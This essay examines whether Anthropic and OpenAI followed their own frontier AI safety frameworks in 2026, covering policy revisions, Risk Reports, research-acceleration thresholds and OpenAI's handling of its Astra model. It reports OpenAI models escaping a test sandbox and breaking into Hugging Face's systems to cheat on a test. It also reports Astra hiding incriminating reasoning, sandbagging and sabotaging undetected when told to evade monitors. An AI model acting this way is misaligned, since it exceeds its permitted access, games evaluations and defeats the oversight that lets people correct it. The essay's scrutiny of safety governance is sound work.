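The current policy would let Anthropic keep training if its security fell short of that level. Version 2.2 required a pause if Anthropic lacked the necessary security, but the company had not yet written the standard for this kind of threshold. It had said only that it expected to need some ASL-4 safeguards.

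Anthropic has retained part of the old commitment. It still promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. But the current text no longer includes steps for withdrawing a model or deleting its weights if those protections prove inadequate.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the two executives rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Version 2.2 only required the company to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead, so the rewrite gave them a veto over this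 kind of decision, although it removed a rule about when to stop.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers its legal duties.

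### Anthropic's reasons

In an explanation published with the new version, Anthropic said the old policy had fulfilled some of its hopes but not others. It said its staff had built the ASL-3 safeguards to comply with the policy, at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

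This is a good reason to stop expecting to persuade other people with thresholds, but a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed the threshold when in doubt, and Anthropic did so with Opus 4.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety at the federal level. Anthropic had counted on governments to help with the highest levels of danger, where it doubted that one company could provide the safeguards alone. It pointed out that RAND considered the top level of RAND's own security scale, meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of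 the policy.

The third reason explains why a promise to pause had become so burdensome. If the required security did not exist, Anthropic might have to stop for years. METR had proposed such promises for exactly this case, so the prospect of a long pause was not by itself an argument against the promise. Anthropic also had to argue that stopping alone would make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

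Whether that argument succeeds depends on what rivals would do and on whether Anthropic's influence reduces the danger by more than its own models increase it. Anthropic is badly placed to judge the second point, because a favorable answer protects its revenue. Version 2.2 also already had an escape clause for the problem of reckless rivals, which would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed for regulation. The new policy made this exception part of the normal procedure, and a Risk Report that relies on a comparison with rivals must cover much the same ground, including what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

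### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defended the rewrite, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He described, for example, pressure to declare that models lacked a dangerous capability.

A commitment to pause could put pressure on the people who test the models. Suppose Anthropic's testers can't rule out that a new model could automate much of the company's research, and crossing that threshold would require security that nobody knows how to build. If the testers report their doubts, the company has to stop training. Everyone involved knows this, so they may look harder for reasons why the model falls short of the threshold, and the finding can change without anyone lying. If crossing the threshold instead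 required a detailed public report, it would be easier for them to be candid.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6 was admittedly subjective, which shows how much room there was for such pressure to influence it. It doesn't show that the pressure affected the result, and crossing that threshold would not have required a pause.

The same reasoning also counts against the new policy. If reaching a threshold can no longer halt training, staff have less reason to prepare safeguards as early as they did for ASL-3. Anthropic hoped the public goals in its Roadmap would put pressure on them instead.

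### Was the policy always open to revision?

Karnofsky also argued that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Version 1.0 supports him on the procedure, since it let the board change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also described its commitments as an early attempt that would almost certainly need correcting. But it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a test. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and it promised to consult governments first. It also promised to manage its finances so that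 it could afford a pause.

A year later, Anthropic introduced version 2.0 as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader of either version would have expected Anthropic to change the tests and levels but keep its promise to pause. Karnofsky is right that the rules allowed the board to remove that promise, but Anthropic had given little warning that this might happen.

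On the public evidence, no model had triggered a required pause by February 2026, so Anthropic revised its commitment before any pause was required and did not breach it.

### How much the new policy can constrain Anthropic

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the new version contained "almost no meaningful commitments" on releasing models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He sympathised with Anthropic for not knowing where every red line should be, but took it as a bad sign that the company could not state any.

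The first criticism is slightly overstated, since Anthropic promised to keep the ASL-3 protections, but it is fair about more dangerous models. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and that the best solution would be for outsiders to decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, it relies on showing its reasoning to people who can embarrass it but can't block a release. It promises to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and in some cases to outside reviewers who may publish their disagreements.

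Dropping the promise may also weaken Anthropic's other promises. If a company can remove a commitment once it expects keeping it to be too burdensome, governments and customers have less reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic answered that it had changed the text openly, before its models reached the higher levels. That is better than quietly lowering the standard or breaking the promise later, but the result may be the same for anyone who had counted on Anthropic to stop.

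### Four revisions and a moving threshold

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes made the company more accountable. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also reduced the number of people who must see the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was very sensitive. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

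Anthropic worked most on the threshold for automating AI research, which a model can meet in two ways. The first, which is hard to test, is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second concerns the pace of progress, and Anthropic changed its definition twice.

Version 3.0 described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers could take this to mean that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the speed at which models improved. In version 3.1, it chose the second meaning, which is harder to meet because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic presented the changes in 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged in the changelog that this one was partly substantive.

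Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power to train a model and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an increase of about 81 times.

The July revision also specified that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from another cause. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the annual increase from ninefold to threefold, but help from AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that it wanted to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, whereas a steady pace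 might simply continue.

That definition is coherent, but it leaves out the risk of sabotage. In the example, Anthropic would depend on AI for half of its progress, so a model that tried to sabotage the company's research would have plenty of opportunity. The policy covers that danger in a separate row, where Anthropic mainly plans to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports.

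### The Roadmap as a record of promises kept

The Roadmap has dates, so it is easier to check than most of Anthropic's promises. Anthropic (2026) logs every change, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of former goals. The table shows where the dated goals stood after the last update, on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
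| Start ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started two |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Set a new goal based on that report, or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | Anthropic announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| Finish the first phase of a mock research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's account |
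| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for them | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
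| Publish a proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI check the records ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
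| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and extended in October to cover data centres |

Anthropic also wanted to publish a roadmap for policymakers, and in July it decided that its Advanced AI Framework met that goal.

The red-teaming result is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and tested it on eight questions from its bug bounties, against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The original goal also covered chemical weapons classifiers, which the comparison did not include. The goal was not an easy one, since Anthropic had only moderate confidence in February that it could meet it.

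The goal on Claude's Constitution went less well. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, including by training models to misbehave and seeing whether its methods caught them. It did some of this, but less than it had intended. It had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data, but stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. That may be sensible, but a check meant to catch rare sabotage will usually find nothing even if it works. Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after its target date and did not replace it.

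A small earlier edit to the same goal gave Anthropic more time. The company had promised to publish a new version of the Constitution within 90 days of updating it internally. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, its deadline would move from early April to late August.

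Anthropic postponed the mock research environment ten days before the first phase was due. It moved the staff and resources to general security improvements, which it thought would do more good. When Anthropic reported on the project in October, it had built prototype environments to see how much extreme security would slow its work, but had not focused on matching physical controls.

Anthropic met or came close to meeting most of the goals that had come due. No goals disappeared the way 31% of the corporate climate targets did, because the archive keeps the ones Anthropic has dropped. But these results cover only eight months, and Anthropic wrote and graded the goals itself. None of the goals would have required it to delay a model.

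### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February 2026 and another in August, which fits the interval it had promised. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered whether its models might act against its wishes. It argued that they were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known faults would probably do little harm. It also thought it very unlikely that tests had missed a severe fault present in all of a model's behaviour. If they had, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

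So the reassurance came largely from the first steps, and Anthropic listed reasons those steps might be wrong. A model might have stronger hidden abilities than its tests suggested, or might recognise more often than Anthropic realised that it was being tested. The policy required Anthropic to publish its analysis but set no level of risk at which the company would have to stop.

The report also covered the threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, though it thought its models had become a key factor since. METR, which reviewed the section, calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by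 15 July, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before that date. The change probably didn't decide the result, though it looks convenient, because it excluded cases where the overall pace was steady or slowing, whereas Anthropic's was rising.

### Crossing the threshold in a stock market filing

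As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

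The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. The company did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff.

These findings can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the definition based on pace requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in its current ones. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time the scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. But outsiders have little to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration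 it expected, and it withheld some of its forecasts from the public.

The decision supports Karnofsky's argument about candour. In February, before the new policy, Anthropic resolved its doubts about Opus 4.6 by finding that the model was below a lower threshold. In November, when such a finding no longer required a pause, it used a forecast to declare that a higher threshold had been met. The policy change may not be the only reason for the difference, because Anthropic's lawyers also had to consider that investors might sue over an undisclosed risk. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

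It is unclear what the policy required next. Its plan for this level includes the moonshot projects, better red-teaming, systematic tests of alignment and the "eyes on everything" records. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had thought its AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, and had expected to finish most of its goals by then. When it announced that the threshold had been met, it had finished the moonshot projects and the red-teaming, but the records and the automated investigations were not due until January. The policy sets no deadline for completing the plan, so Anthropic could continue its work without breaching the policy.

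The rule on outside review also has a gap in its wording. Anthropic must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. In November, Anthropic concluded that its overall progress had met that threshold but that its newest released model had not. A strict reader could conclude that no existing model was highly capable, so no review was due. But the rule is meant to bring in outsiders once AI begins to accelerate its own development, which supports requiring a review. Anthropic can resolve the question by having its next report reviewed in full. That report is due by February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to its schedule.

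### The delay announced on 30 November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, but METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). After reading Anthropic's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own.

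On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay in training, while Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have done both, but the two measures protect against different dangers. If a company trains a model but doesn't release it, customers can't misuse it, but a thief could still steal it and the model could still speed up research inside the company. A delay in training postpones those dangers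 as well.

Amodei said that no particular security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards rules he wanted governments to make for everyone. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require a delay. Its remaining promises to delay development depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

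Version 2.2 might have required a pause. Its highest threshold for AI research also concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress, and Anthropic expected models at that level to need stronger security than ASL-3. If Anthropic had reached that threshold before the security was ready, it would have had to stop training until it was. But Anthropic has since changed the threshold's definition, so it is unclear whether the November finding would have met the old one.

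The voluntary delay is still evidence that Anthropic will slow down when its written policy doesn't require it to. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if slowing down were very costly. Six weeks is a short delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, although a single day's share price is a poor measure of the cost of losing customers to a rival.

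Amodei still rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's own belief, with no test written down in advance. Ortutay reports that for the industry, he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which is nearly what Anthropic had promised for itself until February.

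Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. That version contains no standard that the company must meet before ending the delay.

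## Did OpenAI follow its Preparedness Framework, including when Astra reached the top threshold?

No model had clearly triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company removed it. OpenAI's framework still included a promise to halt development when tests in August 2026 suggested that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerous enough to trigger it. OpenAI's response is the best evidence so far of how a company behaves when its framework requires it to stop. OpenAI had already made several smaller safety promises, with mixed results.

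### Promises and tests before April 2025

In July 2023, five months before its first framework, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

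The pledge set an amount but no schedule. If it came to 400 million hours of chip time over four years, OpenAI could have kept it by providing 100 million hours a year, or by providing 10 million a year for three years and 370 million in the fourth. So nobody could prove a breach after ten months, however little OpenAI had provided by then. In August 2024, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to spend at least 20% of computing resources on safety efforts across the whole company. This reinterpretation favoured OpenAI, because it could then count work on ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards towards a pledge it had made for research on superhuman AI.

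The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set no minimum time for testing, so the short schedule did not breach it if the testers finished. The framework allowed a release only if the risk with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium in the results it published in August.

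OpenAI's record on fine-tuning is harder to defend. In its 2023 framework, it promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, since an attacker might give a model extra training in, say, virology. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent and with older, less capable models. If the report was right, OpenAI had breached its 2023 framework. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that its methods were the best it could manage. Days later it published a new version of the framework, which mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the company plans to release a model's weights. In its change log, OpenAI described the new passage as more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities and did not mention that it had dropped a promise.

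The day before that revision, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. It was weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models, and the 2023 framework contained no clear promise to publish a report with every release. But OpenAI had promised the White House that it would report on all significant new models, and OpenAI itself decided which models were significant. It published some test results for GPT-4.1 on a web page the following month.

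### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In its announcement, OpenAI said it had cut its risk levels to two, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. It also changed much of what the levels meant and how it would check them.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | No longer covered |
| Tests during development | After every twofold increase in effective compute, among other occasions | Only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release |
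| Outside checks on test results | Audits by qualified third parties | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Releasing a High model | Only after safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Only after safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical in biology | Includes helping anyone at all to make a known weapon | Leaves that out |
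| Critical in cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Doing so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

Most of these changes gave OpenAI more freedom. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for no longer tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused the company from tracking it.

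The cybersecurity threshold, by contrast, became easier to reach. The old version required a model that could break into all software, which might never exist. The new version required one that could break into many important systems, which was plausible within a few years. Both versions also counted a model as Critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore made its promise to halt easier to trigger in cybersecurity, the only area where a model was about to trigger it.

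### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, the company must secure such a model against theft, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment, which means the model acting against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

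The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law and argued that it had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. The framework entry that requires them contains no exception. Nearly a year before the dispute, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, and the critics read the framework the same way.

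OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the danger the safeguards are meant to address. OpenAI had written there that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI took this to mean that the safeguards were required only for a model with both abilities. It said that indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report.

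OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that can't act alone for long is much less likely to do serious damage on its own initiative, and the phrase about autonomy must have been there for some reason. But an appendix to the framework already allowed for this argument, listing evidence that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously as one of several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and then argued, in the safeguards report to its advisory group, that the model's lack of autonomy met it.

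The difference matters when the autonomy tests are inconclusive. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI must then add some other protection, such as monitoring, before its staff use the model widely, whereas under its own reading it can decide that the model probably lacks autonomy and add nothing. OpenAI had itself listed long-range autonomy among the abilities whose dangers it did not yet understand well enough to track fully, so a judgment about autonomy was an awkward basis for an exemption.

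The critics' reading fits the framework's wording better than OpenAI's does, but the wording is too ambiguous to say that OpenAI clearly breached it. OpenAI reinterpreted the framework and announced the new reading together with the model it exempted. If OpenAI had amended the framework first, people could have objected before the outcome was decided.

### A safety test that became a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part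 II* points out that nobody had instructed them to target the company.

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

The framework had helped to create the danger, because in it OpenAI promised, as Anthropic had, to test versions of its models that hardly ever refuse requests. Such testing is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it also means running a capable hacking model without one of its main protections. The framework has detailed guidance on drawing out a model's abilities and much less on containing the model during the tests.

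OpenAI had promised to isolate workloads and to control networks for models at the High level. It had such controls, but they failed. We can't determine whether they met the promised standard, because it is a list of good practices that doesn't specify what level of attack the controls must withstand. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, a weakness METR also found when it tested the system.

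### What the halt clause required

OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It also promised that any Critical model would have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development, even if it did not plan to release the model.

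The word "specified" greatly weakens the clause, because OpenAI has to stop only until it has decided what the protections should be. The separate promise about safeguards during development requires OpenAI to have protections that work, but does not require it to stop.

OpenAI also left open whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough, whether "development" includes safety tests, and whether work on the model's successors must stop too. The 2023 text was clearer. It applied to models that OpenAI forecast would become Critical, and it exempted development that improves safety. It also gave a hypothetical hacking example in which a model is forecast to become Critical within six months. The company stops training the model and agrees on protections, and it goes ahead with the training that would make the model Critical only after an outside auditor confirms that the protections are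 adequate.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, and that update would have been the natural place to specify the missing standards. AI Lab Watch noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. By August 2026, OpenAI still had not published the update.

### From suspicion to release in four weeks

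OpenAI had far less warning than in its hypothetical case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The table combines that post with the company's later accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What continued or stayed paused |
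|---|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| For two weeks after the incident | Paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | Other training continued |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Astra work that met the controls continued |
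| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause | The largest planned training run stayed on hold, while smaller training and tests continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Access to its most advanced hacking abilities stayed limited |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

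The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The larger runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra.

Under the new controls, if monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also reported great cost and delays to its research, though it gave no figure. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's pause as the first time the company had stopped any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

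### Did OpenAI carry out the clause?

A defender of OpenAI could argue that, read narrowly, the halt clause first applied on 1 September, when the company confirmed that Astra was Critical. On 7 August it had established only that it couldn't rule this out, and the 2025 framework, unlike Anthropic's version 2.2, had no general rule that doubt counts as crossing a threshold. The safeguards were ready by 1 September, and on this reading OpenAI had started to restrict work on Astra 25 days earlier than it had to.

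On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of its reasoning. It paused the Astra work that did not meet them. Even if the clause applied from that day, announcing these controls may count as specifying a Critical standard, in which case the required halt ended almost immediately. A total stop would also have prevented OpenAI from testing Astra's safeguards, which can hardly have been the clause's purpose. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported the slowdown as something the framework required.

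The opposite reading rests on the word "halt", because OpenAI never stopped developing Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and its posts describe a slower pace of scaling. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". A reader of the framework in 2025 would have expected a company with a Critical model to stop making it more capable until it had written down a standard for doing so safely.

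OpenAI also probably had not specified such a standard by 7 August. For High models, the framework has a two-page security standard and tables of acceptable safeguards with ways to test them. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for Critical models. On 18 August it wrote that over the previous weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, which suggests that it was still writing the specification while work on Astra continued.

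On this reading, the restart on 28 August is the most troubling event. OpenAI resumed a large training run, apparently to build a more capable successor, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, because its announcement of the restart mentions no independent audit like the one in its 2023 example.

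The two readings share most of the facts but differ on what counts as specifying a standard, which OpenAI's clause does not define. In practice, OpenAI treated an instruction to halt development as an instruction to halt only development that did not meet its new controls. That restriction was real and evidently burdened the company, but it was narrower than the clause's plain wording. "Reinterpreted" fits this better than "kept" or "breached". If OpenAI did not specify its standard until late August, and if reasonable doubt was enough to trigger the clause, then its continued work on Astra in the meantime was a breach. The public evidence doesn't show whether either condition was met.

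### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI could release a Critical model only if its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and its own leaders made that judgement. OpenAI published better evidence on misuse than on misalignment.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block harmful requests, which are necessary because a model that complies with about one in twelve test attacks would not be safe enough alone. It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The framework explicitly allows OpenAI to rely on trusted users as a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue,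 so the restriction had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the restriction would also delay some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI built a misalignment test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

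That is a striking improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports less reassuring results. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and referred readers to signs that the model may know when it is being tested.

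The framework suggests, as an illustration, that monitoring for High models could be judged by having testers train or imitate a hostile AI agent and checking that the monitors catch its harmful behaviour with a high success rate. By that standard, Astra's results look poor for a model one level higher. OpenAI says it relies mainly on alignment and uses monitoring as an additional layer, which the framework permits because one convincing argument can be enough. The case for release therefore depended heavily on tests of Astra's behaviour, which a model could distort if it knew it was being watched.

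OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it had reached the Critical threshold. It's hard to say what result would have obliged OpenAI to wait, because there is no numerical standard for "sufficiently". None of this shows that the safeguards were inadequate.

### The framework or the incident?

Part of OpenAI's slowdown that summer began before anyone applied the Critical threshold to Astra, so the framework does not explain all of it. Axios reported that OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August.

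OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause also shifted. On 18 August it gave both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra as background to its slowdown, and told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. On 1 September it wrote that the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. In the system card, too, strict controls follow the incident, and the finding about Astra comes "soon after". So the pause that drew the most attention is weak evidence that OpenAI follows its framework, because a company with no framework might well have stopped some training after its models had broken into another company.

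The framework's effect is clearer in how OpenAI treated Astra. Astra had no part in the break-in, so the incident alone gave OpenAI less reason to single it out. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI paused non-compliant Astra work and extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. It also told the public that an unreleased model might be Critical before it had finished its evaluations. A government official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. These steps follow closely from having a defined threshold, a routine for testing against it, and a written expectation that the company will act when a model reaches it.

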